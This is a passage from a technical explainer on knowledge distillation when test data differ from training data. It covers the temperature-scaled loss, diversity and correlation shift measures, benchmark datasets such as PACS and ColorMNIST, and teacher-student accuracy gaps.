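# Knowledge Distillation under Distribution Shift: Why Small Student Models Fail, What Helps, and How to Measure It

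## Distillation and the problem of changed data

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Engineers use it when the larger network is too big or too slow for the device that has to run it. Suppose a company wants a phone app that names whatever is in front of the camera. Its engineers train a large classifier on photographs of things like dogs, horses and guitars, distil it into a network small enough for the phone, and find that the small network does well on new photographs. Then a user points the phone at a child's drawing of a dog. The right answer is still "dog", but the drawing has no fur, shading or background, and the training photographs included nothing like it. The student's good score on photographs does not show whether it will recognise such drawings, or whether it will do so as often as its teacher.

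Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed an ensemble, a set of models that vote on each answer, into a single small model before the technique was called distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised and named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Other compression techniques change the large network itself, for instance by deleting some of its weights. As Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, distillation leaves the teacher as it is and trains a separate network. The student can therefore have a quite different architecture. Their survey covers uses well beyond image classifiers, including large language models and the diffusion models that generate images.

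### Logits, softmax and temperature

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and the class with the highest one is the network's answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum. Distillation adds a temperature $\tau$, which divides the logits first:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

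Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $C$ is the number of classes and $p_i(\tau)$ is the resulting probability. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax.

For a photograph of a dog, the teacher might produce logits of 4 for dog, 2 for horse and 0 for guitar. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 4, dividing the logits by 4 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The classes stay in the same order, but the distribution is flatter, or "softer", and the wrong answers now have about half of the probability.

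The human label for this photograph is "dog", which as a distribution is (1, 0, 0). It treats horse and guitar as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels or soft targets, also show that the picture is more like a horse than a guitar. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a BMW, which a good classifier will rarely mistake for a garbage truck and far more rarely for a carrot. This extra information, which researchers call "dark knowledge", also differs between images with the same label. One handwritten 2 may look a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7. Soft labels give the student more information per example than human labels do, and the training signal varies less between examples, so the student can often learn from less data than the teacher needed.

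Temperature matters because this information is almost invisible when the teacher is confident. In their handwriting example, Hinton and colleagues imagine a 2 for which the teacher puts the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion. The thousandfold difference is informative, but both probabilities are too small to affect the loss much. Raising the temperature to $\tau$ takes the $\tau$-th root of every ratio between two probabilities. At temperature 4, odds of one in a million become about one in 32, which is large enough to affect the loss. A very high temperature, however, pushes all the ratios towards 1, which obscures the differences between them.

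### The vanilla distillation loss

Vanilla distillation, the original method, trains the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities and usually the true labels as well. For one training example the loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\tau^2 \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i(\tau)\,\log\frac{p_i(\tau)}{q_i(\tau)} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\log q_y(1)$$

where

- $p_i(\tau)$ and $q_i(\tau)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class $i$ at temperature $\tau$,
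- $y$ is the true class, so that $q_y(1)$ is the student's probability for the right answer at temperature 1,
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on imitating the teacher.

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The last term, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy with the label. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average of $L$ over the training set, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

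For the dog photograph, a student with logits 4 for dog, 0 for horse and 2 for guitar gives "dog" the same probability as the teacher does, 0.87. Its cross-entropy with the label is therefore also the same as the teacher's, 0.14, even though it has horse and guitar the wrong way round. The first term of the loss, the divergence, penalizes this error. The divergence is 0.20 at temperature 1 and, with the factor $\tau^2$, 0.97 at temperature 4. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 and the temperature at 4, the error accounts for nearly all of this student's loss.

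The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the two terms in proportion as the temperature changes. Without it, the gradient of the teacher term with respect to a student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/\tau$. At high temperatures $q_i - p_i$ itself shrinks roughly as $1/\tau$, so the gradient shrinks roughly as $1/\tau^2$. Hinton and colleagues also show that in the high-temperature limit, if each network's logits average zero, distillation reduces to minimising the squared difference between the two sets of logits, which is what Caruana's group had done. At lower temperatures the loss gives less weight to classes with very negative logits. This could help, because ordinary training hardly constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise, but it could also discard useful information.

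Published versions of the loss differ less than they appear to. Berezovskiy and Morozov (2023), in *Weight Averaging Improves Knowledge Distillation under Domain Shift*, write only $-\tau^2 \sum_i p_i(\tau) \log q_i(\tau)$. They drop the part of the divergence that depends only on the teacher, which does not affect the student's gradient. They also omit the labels, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to 1.

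The weight can cause more serious errors, because papers attach it to different terms. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of distillation methods on changed data, puts $\alpha$ on the teacher term, as in the formula above. *On-Device Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts its weight $\lambda$ on the label term and sets it to 0.1, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.9. *Distribution Shift Matters for Knowledge Distillation with Webly Collected Images* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the label term a fixed weight of 1 and multiplies the transfer term by a $\lambda$ that can be any positive number; the same balance would need a $\lambda$ of 9. Anyone who copies a setting from one paper into another's code should first check which term the weight multiplies. They should also check for the factor $\tau^2$, which does not appear in the printed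 equations of *ShiftKD* or *On-Device Domain Generalization*. At temperature 4, leaving it out makes the teacher term sixteen times weaker, which changes a 9:1 weighting of teacher term to label term into 9:16.

### Training on some domains and testing on another

A student without a teacher learns from labels alone. The standard way to do this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out the reasoning. What one would like to minimise is the expected loss over the whole distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels. Nobody has access to that distribution, only to $n$ examples drawn from it, so one minimises the average loss over those instead:

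$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th input and its label, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example, such as the cross-entropy. If the data come from several sources, ordinary training pools them. The average loss is a reasonable estimate of the expected loss as long as future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Distillation depends on the same condition, because its loss compares student and teacher only on the training inputs. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) notes that a training set, especially a small one, may not cover the inputs the student receives in use.

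A domain, or environment, is a set of data drawn from one distribution, such as photographs or sketches. Test data are familiar (in-distribution) if they come from the training distribution and shifted (out-of-distribution, or OOD) if they come from a different one. Shifted data may include content that was absent from training, or a cue that no longer goes with the same label. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) applies the same definitions to distilled language models, and defines a model as robust if its performance does not fall substantially when the distribution changes.

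The dataset closest to the phone example is PACS, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. It has 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Earlier collections consisted of photographs taken with different cameras or gathered in different ways, and Li and colleagues thought them too easy. They also thought them poorly motivated, because a developer who lacks photographs of some kind can usually get more, while enough sketches, or paintings in a particular style, may not exist.

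Berezovskiy and Morozov describe the experimental setting most plainly. There are several source domains and one target domain, whose distribution differs from all of them. The researcher trains the teacher on the source domains, distils it into the student on the same data, and measures the student's accuracy on the target. The researcher may not use target images, with or without labels, to train either network or to choose settings. The experiment is repeated with each domain as the target. When sketches are the target, for example, the 6,062 photographs, paintings and cartoons are used for training and validation, and the 3,929 sketches for testing. This test is somewhat easier than the one the phone app faced, because the app had only photographs to learn from, while a network trained on three styles of picture has at least some evidence that style does not determine the label.

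Berezovskiy and Morozov start with a teacher that already performs well on new domains and ask how much of that ability passes to the student. They measure this by the distillation gain, which is the student's accuracy minus that of the same small network trained on labels alone. Zhang and colleagues instead want a robust student even when the teacher is not robust, so the student must do more than copy the teacher faithfully.

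Two related problems with similar names are easy to confuse with this one. In domain adaptation, the developer trains the model using data from the target domain, typically without labels. Our app's engineers would be doing this if they collected a few thousand unlabelled drawings before release and trained on them. In domain generalisation, the developer has data only from the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance how the data will change.

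Data-free distillation is used when the teacher's original training data are unavailable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, list privacy, copyright and confidentiality among the possible reasons. Size can be another. Tang and colleagues note that the ImageNet image collection takes up 138 gigabytes, while a network trained on it needs only 85 megabytes. The developer then distils on artificial images or images from the web, which differ from the originals. A web search for "cat", for example, also returns cartoon cats and tins of cat food. The "distribution shift" in the title of Tang and colleagues' paper refers to this difference. The student still has to perform on data like the teacher's own. In the phone example, by contrast, the original photographs are available for distillation, and the test images are new to both networks.

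### The networks and their starting weights

Most of the experiments use residual networks, or ResNets. These are image classifiers in which each block adds its input to its output. The number in a ResNet's name is how many layers it has. The teacher is usually ResNet-50 and the student is usually ResNet-18. The sizes below come from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, except for the MobileNetV3-Small sizes, which come from Zhou and colleagues. MobileNetV3-Small is a network designed for phones.

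| Network | Parameters | File size | Multiply-add operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 98 MB | 4.1 billion |
| ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 | 25.0 million | 96 MB | 4.2 billion |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 83 MB | 3.7 billion |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 45 MB | 1.8 billion |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.5 million | 6 MB | 0.06 billion |

The ResNet parameter counts assume 1,000 output classes. PACS has seven, so the last layer is smaller, which removes about two million parameters from ResNet-50 and half a million from ResNet-18. ResNet-18 is a rather large student, at nearly half the size of its teacher. MobileNetV3-Small has about a seventeenth of ResNet-50's parameters, but even that is too many for the cheapest connected devices, which typically have under 512 kilobytes of working memory, according to Zhou and colleagues.

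These networks seldom start from random weights. Most are pretrained, which means they first learn from a large general dataset, here usually ImageNet, and then continue training on the task of interest. Berezovskiy and Morozov start both teachers and students from pretrained weights. Pretraining limits the sense in which a test domain is "unseen". ImageNet consists largely of photographs, so when the photographs of PACS are the target, the networks have not trained on those photographs but have already learned from many others, which makes sketches a much stricter test.

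## Telling diversity shift from correlation shift

The phone app fails on a child's drawing because that style is new to it. It could also fail on an ordinary photograph. Suppose nearly all the dogs in the training photographs were indoors and nearly all the horses outdoors. A student can then do well in training by relying on the background, and it may label a dog in a field as a horse, even though its training photographs included many dogs and many fields. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) call the change from photographs to drawings a diversity shift and the change in the dogs' surroundings a correlation shift. They define a measure of each, and Zhang and colleagues adopted both for their distillation benchmark.

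### The two definitions

Ye and colleagues divide an input's features into causal features $Z_1$, which determine the label, and non-causal features $Z_2$, which do not. In the phone example, the animal's shape is causal, while the drawing style and background are non-causal. They assume that the same rule assigns labels in the training and test data, and that each class is equally common in both. If the frequencies differ, a researcher can reweight the examples to even them out.

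Let $p$ be the probability density of the training data and $q$ that of the test data. The non-causal features fall into two sets:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{z \in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z) = 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{z \in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z) \neq 0\}$$

The product is zero when either density is zero, so $\mathcal{S}$ contains the features that occur in only one of the two datasets, such as a style missing from training. $\mathcal{T}$ contains the features that occur in both. The two shifts are

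$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

where

- $|p(z) - q(z)|$ is simply the density in whichever dataset has the feature, because the other density is zero,
- $p(y \mid z)$ and $q(y \mid z)$ are the probabilities of label $y$ given the feature, so the sum over labels measures how much the feature's relation to the label has changed,
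- $\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}$ gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. $D_{\text{div}}$ is half of the two datasets' combined probability on $\mathcal{S}$, and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is at most half of their combined probability on $\mathcal{T}$. Each dataset has a total probability of 1, so the two shifts add up to at most 1 and cannot both be large. If training and test data have no style in common, the correlation shift in style is zero by definition.

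### A diversity shift worked out

Take a training set that is 60% photographs and 40% art paintings, and a test set that is 20% photographs and 80% cartoons. Suppose that style is the only non-causal feature and that every style has the same mix of dogs, horses and other classes. Paintings occur only in training and cartoons only in the test, so

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.4 - 0| + |0 - 0.8|\big) = 0.6$$

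Photographs occur in both the training and test sets, so they belong to $\mathcal{T}$ and add nothing to the diversity shift. They also add nothing to the correlation shift, because a photograph is as likely to show a dog in the test set as in training. Neither measure reflects the fall in their share from 60% to 20%. The total variation distance between the two style distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, includes this change and is 0.8.

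This omission can matter more than it does here. If the training data were 99% photographs and 1% sketches and the test data had the opposite proportions, diversity shift and correlation shift would both be zero. A student could still do badly because it had very few sketches to learn from.

### ColorMNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky et al. (2019) built the standard example of a correlation shift from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9). They flipped a random 25% of the labels, then coloured each digit red or green to match its resulting label, except in a set fraction of cases. That fraction is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

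The two training environments are the same size, with 30,000 images each in the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes. Colour therefore agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data and 10% of the test data. Red and green are each about half of both datasets. For either colour, the probability of the label that usually goes with it drops from 0.85 to 0.10, and the probability of the other label rises from 0.15 to 0.90:

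$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.5\,(0.75 + 0.75) + 0.5\,(0.75 + 0.75)\big] = 0.75$$

No colour is new, so the diversity shift is zero.

The table below gives reference points for interpreting scores on this dataset. Its first three rows follow from how the dataset is built, and the rest are Arjovsky and colleagues' results for small networks.

| Predictor | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
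|---|---|---|
| Uses colour alone | 85 | 10 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 |
| Recognises every shape and ignores colour | 75 | 75 |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Network with ordinary training on coloured images | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network with invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |

A classifier that uses only shape cannot exceed 75% accuracy, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. Colour predicts the label more often than that in training, so a method that only minimises training error will rely on colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour, and shows that ordinary training then gets only 10% of the test data right. A real network reaches 17.1%, still far worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues' teacher and students all score between about 10%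 and 13%, so they rely almost entirely on colour.

In the training data, the only sign that colour is unreliable is that it predicts the label better in one environment than in the other. Invariant risk minimisation uses this difference by looking for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. The smaller the difference, the more data such a method needs. In the simplified model of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the estimation error contains the factor $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ, so halving the difference requires about four times as many examples.

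### Estimating the shifts in real data

In ColorMNIST, everyone knows that colour is the non-causal feature. In a collection of photographs nobody has a list of such features, and Ye and colleagues use a neural network to find them:

1. Take equal numbers of labelled examples from the training and test environments, with every class equally represented.
2. Train a network to tell which environment each example comes from. One part of the network turns the image into eight numbers, its features, and another part predicts the environment from these features and the label.
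3. Estimate how densely the training and test examples fill the space of features. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small smooth bump on each example and adding up the bumps.
4. Assign places where either density is practically zero to $\mathcal{S}$, and places where both are clearly above zero to $\mathcal{T}$.
5. Approximate the two integrals by averaging over 10,000 random points, with weights that correct for how the points were drawn. Bayes' theorem supplies $p(y \mid z)$ from separate density estimates for each class.

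The network needs the label as well as the image to tell training examples from test examples. In a simplified ColorMNIST without label noise, a red 7 looks the same in both environments. Red usually goes with the other label in training, so the network can recognise the image as a likely test example only from the combination of colour and label. General-purpose distances between sets of images don't detect this change in how colour and label are paired. When Ye and colleagues varied the colour correlation, the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08.

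The eight numbers may also encode causal features. This should do little harm, because causal features occur in both environments and have the same relation to the label in each.

They tested the estimates by using one training environment and changing the colour correlation in the test environment by known amounts. The formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the method estimated 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0. It put the shifts in the right order but underestimated the large ones. When they replaced red and green with blue in the test data, the method correctly identified a diversity shift, which it estimated at 0.93.

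Some of Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the method is less stable across architectures than they say. With one network, the estimated correlation shift of ColorMNIST ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across data splits after 500 epochs (passes through the data), and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. With another network, one estimate of the diversity shift on PACS was 2.68, though the true value cannot exceed 1. A difference of 0.1 between the estimates for two datasets is therefore weak evidence that their shifts differ.

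The procedure also requires labelled examples from the test domain. The engineers of the phone app would need correctly labelled drawings, and if they had those, they could simply train on them. A researcher can use the estimate to describe a benchmark, and a company can use it to find out why a deployed model is failing, but neither can use it to predict a shift they have no examples of.

### The five datasets

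Zhang and colleagues chose three datasets with mainly diversity shift and two with mainly correlation shift. The shift values below are Ye and colleagues' estimates, with standard errors over five runs, omitted if they round to zero.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | 4 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
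| DomainNet | about 590,000 | 345 | 6 | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| CelebA-Blond | 49,980 | 2 | 3 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| ColorMNIST | 60,000 or 70,000, depending on the version | 2 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

OfficeHome has pictures of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs. DomainNet is a much larger collection of the same type, with styles ranging from photographs to quick line drawings. (Zhang and colleagues' table gives it 58,000 images, which seems to be missing a digit.) Scores on PACS and OfficeHome are usually averages over the four possible target domains. The training and test environments of CelebA-Blond and ColorMNIST are fixed, because reshuffling them would destroy the correlation each dataset is meant to have.

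CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. In the blond-hair version, the label is whether the person is blond, and gender is the shortcut. The two training environments together contain 22,880 blond women and 1,386 blond men, and these counts are reversed for people who are not blond. The test environment has 362 people in each of the four groups. The total is 49,980, as in the table, although both benchmark papers give 27,040 in their text.

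In CelebA-Blond, a model that used only gender would score 94% in training and 50% in the test, so the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.44. The estimate of 0.29 is again too low. Gender becomes uninformative at test time, whereas the shortcut in ColorMNIST points to the wrong answer. A student that relies partly on gender can therefore still get a respectable average score, but its errors will be concentrated among blond men and non-blond women.

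The size of a shift does not measure difficulty, as Ye and colleagues stress. Camelyon17, a two-class set of tissue images from different hospitals, has an estimated diversity shift of 1.07, with a standard error of 0.80, yet a small network with ordinary training classifies 94.7% of the images correctly. The same kind of network scores only 63.3% on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes and a shift of 0.17.

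Ye and colleagues also estimated both shifts between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original. People can hardly see a difference between the two sets. The diversity shift is 0.01, but the correlation shift is 0.49, nearly as large as that of ColorMNIST. This could help explain why networks do worse on the new photographs, though the estimate does not identify which features are responsible.

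### Why the distinction matters for choosing a method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared several training methods designed for shifted data on seven datasets in DomainBed, a common test suite, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of them. Ye and colleagues suspected that pooling datasets with different kinds of shift had hidden real differences between the methods. They tested 15 specialised algorithms on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from different camera locations) and three with mainly correlation shift (ColorMNIST, CelebA and NICO, in which animals and vehicles appear against different backgrounds).

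An algorithm gained a point for each dataset on which it scored above the error bar of ordinary training, and lost one for each on which it scored below. No algorithm had a positive total on both groups. These are the five that had one on either:

| Algorithm | Four diversity-shift datasets | Three correlation-shift datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RSC, which hides the features that the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
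| MMD, which makes feature distributions similar across domains | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet, which discourages reliance on style | +1 | −2 |
| VREx, which evens out the loss across domains | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst group | −1 | +1 |

The totals count small and large margins equally. Ordinary training had a standard error of 0.0 on PACS, so SagNet earned a point there for being 0.1 percentage points better. Invariant risk minimisation also earned only one point on ColorMNIST, where it scored 60.2% against 29.9% for ordinary training. Both figures depend on having chosen the settings with data from the test distribution. On the real photographs, invariant risk minimisation was 1.8 points worse than ordinary training on CelebA and within the error bar on NICO, so success on ColorMNIST is a poor guide to how a method will handle less artificial shortcuts.

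ImageNet-V2 provided a small test of whether the estimates can guide the choice of method. Its shift is mainly correlation shift, so algorithms that do well on diversity shift should have no advantage there. Ordinary training scored 32.4%, ahead of SagNet at 31.0% and RSC at 28.3%. This is consistent with the estimates, but it is a result from only one dataset.

Later papers report some exceptions. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proposes an algorithm that perturbs each domain's images to remove features that vary between domains. It beat ordinary training on two datasets with correlation shift (ColorMNIST and NICO) and two with diversity shift (PACS and Terra Incognita). The method in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) beat ordinary training on all of DomainBed's real datasets,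 for example by 88.4% to 86.7% on PACS, but was weaker on the synthetic ones. That comparison used validation data from the test domain, which the makers of a phone app would not have. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) starts from the premise that no algorithm is best on every dataset, and proposes training a model to choose the algorithm from measurable properties of a dataset, such as its size and imbalance.

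Larger pretrained models show the same divide. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) trained a simple classifier on the features of two large image models, CLIP and EVA. The classifiers did better on unseen styles in PACS and OfficeHome than a ResNet-50 did on familiar data, but they improved little on ColorMNIST and CelebA. Large pretraining sets probably contain many drawings and clip-art images, so these styles are less new to the models. But pretraining doesn't change the ColorMNIST training labels, so using colour still helps a classifier fit them.

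### Changes in P(X) and P(Y|X)

Many papers describe distribution shift in simpler terms. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, while the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. A caption in Zhang and colleagues' paper equates diversity shift with a change in $P(X)$ and correlation shift with a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, although the paper's own formulas are those of Ye and colleagues. *OOD-Chameleon* likewise states that a spurious correlation implies a shift in $P(Y \mid X)$. The two descriptions often disagree:

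| Change from training to test | By the formulas above | In terms of $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs fall from 60% to 20% of images | Neither shift | $P(X)$ changes |
| A new style appears | Diversity shift | $P(X)$ changes |
| Gender stops predicting hair colour (CelebA-Blond) | Correlation shift | $P(X)$ changes |
| Colour reverses its relation to the label (ColorMNIST) | Correlation shift | Both change |

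CelebA-Blond shows the problem most clearly. The probability that a man is blond rises from 6% in training to 50% in the test set, which is a correlation shift. But a photograph of a blond man shows blond hair in either environment, so the label given the whole photograph has not changed. The test set just contains more photographs of blond men. In general, if the image reveals all the causal features and these alone determine the label, $P(Y \mid X)$ cannot change.

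ColorMNIST is different because of its label noise. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colour after flipping some of the labels, so the colour carries information about the flips that the digit's shape does not. When an image's shape and colour both point to "high", the label is "high" with 94% probability in training but only 25% in the test. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a version in which $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. They coloured the digits at random, then used different selection probabilities to decide which images went into each environment. Selection can therefore create a shortcut without any change in how labels are assigned.

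Backgrounds can produce either shift, depending on how researchers divide the images. Ye and colleagues split NICO so that backgrounds predicted whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle, and the estimated correlation shift was 0.24. The domains of NICO++, a related dataset, differ in background. *ODP-Bench* (2025) suggests that the shift in NICO++ is mostly a change in $P(X)$, which might explain why nearly all the methods it tested could predict how accuracy would vary on that dataset.

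*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. It attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the labels and some of the features, which fits CelebA-Blond better than a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ does. It also notes that a model can fill in small gaps in the training data from neighbouring examples, but not gaps as wide as the pattern it has to learn. The definition of $\mathcal{S}$ does not distinguish between small and wide gaps. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) adds that $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ can change together, and that several causes can lead to the same covariate shift, so a remedy for one kind of change may be insufficient.

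### Newer measures

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that $P(Y \mid X)$ is undefined for inputs that the training distribution doesn't contain. If it contains no sketches, any measure of how $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed for sketches depends on an arbitrary training value. They instead use optimal transport, which matches training examples with test examples so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The covariate shift $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the average distance between matched inputs, plus a small term that keeps the matching smooth. The concept shift $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average difference between the labels of matched examples. In the earlier example, the fall in the share of photographs would count toward $S_{\text{cov}}$, because some photographs would have to be matched with cartoons.

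The two quantities limit how large the test error $\epsilon_T$ can be, given the training error $\epsilon_S$:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}$$

Here $L_h$ is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change with its input, and $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ are the fastest rates at which the loss can change with the output and the label, respectively. Chen and Xia tested the bound on ColorMNIST and PACS, measuring distances between the features that enter the network's last layer. The bound followed the test error closely on ColorMNIST. It was much looser on PACS, but still rose and fell with the error during each training run. Because the distances depend on the network's features, the measured shifts can differ between a teacher and its student on the same images. Like Ye and colleagues' method, this one needs labelled test data.

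Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to tell which dataset an example comes from. One classifier sees only the input and the other also sees the label. If $Z$ is the dataset, the total information about it splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

$I(Z; X)$ measures how much the input reveals about the dataset, and $I(Z; Y \mid X)$ measures how much the label adds. Subtracting the second classifier's loss from the first's gives an estimate of $I(Z; Y \mid X)$, which is zero if only $P(X)$ changes.

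Applying the formula to the two correlation-shift datasets again shows how far the categories differ. If only shape and colour matter in a ColorMNIST image, the total is 0.32 out of a possible 0.69 (ln 2), and the label contributes 0.25 of that 0.32. In CelebA-Blond the label contributes nothing if the photograph shows the hair colour clearly. A monitor based on $I(Z; Y \mid X)$ alone would therefore detect the reversed colours but miss the gender shortcut.

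The total cannot exceed 0.69, so the more easily a classifier can separate the inputs, the less the label can add. Photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart, so $I(Z; Y \mid X)$ must be close to zero for them, even if the annotators followed different rules for each. Oda therefore treats a low value in such cases as inconclusive.

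## Why a student can fail where its teacher does not

Suppose the phone app's teacher recognises a child's drawing as a dog and the distilled student does not. The student may be too small, its training may not have determined how it should respond to drawings, or it may rely on a cue that the teacher does not use. Studies of these causes use two comparisons, and a student can appear to fail on one and succeed on the other.

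### The teacher-student gap and the distillation gain

The teacher-student gap is the teacher's accuracy minus the distilled student's on the same test data. It shows how much accuracy the company gives up by deploying the small network. The distillation gain, measured against the same small network trained without a teacher, shows whether distillation was worth doing. If $A_T$, $A_S$ and $A_0$ are the accuracies of the teacher, the distilled student and the undistilled network, then

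$$A_T - A_0 = \underbrace{(A_T - A_S)}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{(A_S - A_0)}_{\text{gain}}$$

The table applies this to vanilla distillation in two studies. All scores are for shifted data, and the gaps and gains come from unrounded scores.

| Study and dataset | Teacher (%) | Distilled (%) | Undistilled (%) | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, DOSCO-2k | 60.2 | 47.4 | 42.9 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
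| Zhou and colleagues, speech | 91.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 26.2 | 8.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, PACS | 82.1 | 73.6 | 72.3 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, OfficeHome | 64.9 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PACS | 82.6 | 81.1 | 76.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, OfficeHome | 70.7 | 65.4 | 63.5 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DomainNet | 38.8 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
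| Zhang and colleagues, CelebA-Blond | 84.7 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ColorMNIST | 11.9 | 12.9 | 11.0 | −0.9 | 1.9 |

DOSCO-2k is a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built from seven image collections, with subjects ranging from aircraft to pets. They sorted the images in each class into ten groups by visual context, trained on half the groups and tested on the rest. Distillation closed about a quarter of the 17.3-point gap between the undistilled network and the teacher. The speech test, in which the networks had to recognise 35 commands from new speakers, had both the largest gap and the largest gain.

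The gaps are smaller in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because their student, ResNet-18, is much larger than the MobileNetV3-Small that Zhou and colleagues used for images. A study should also report the accuracy itself, because a student can beat both its teacher and the undistilled network and still get 87% of the images wrong, as in the ColorMNIST row.

### Agreement on the training inputs leaves other inputs open

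Because the distillation loss covers only the training inputs, two students can match the teacher perfectly there and still behave differently on everything else.

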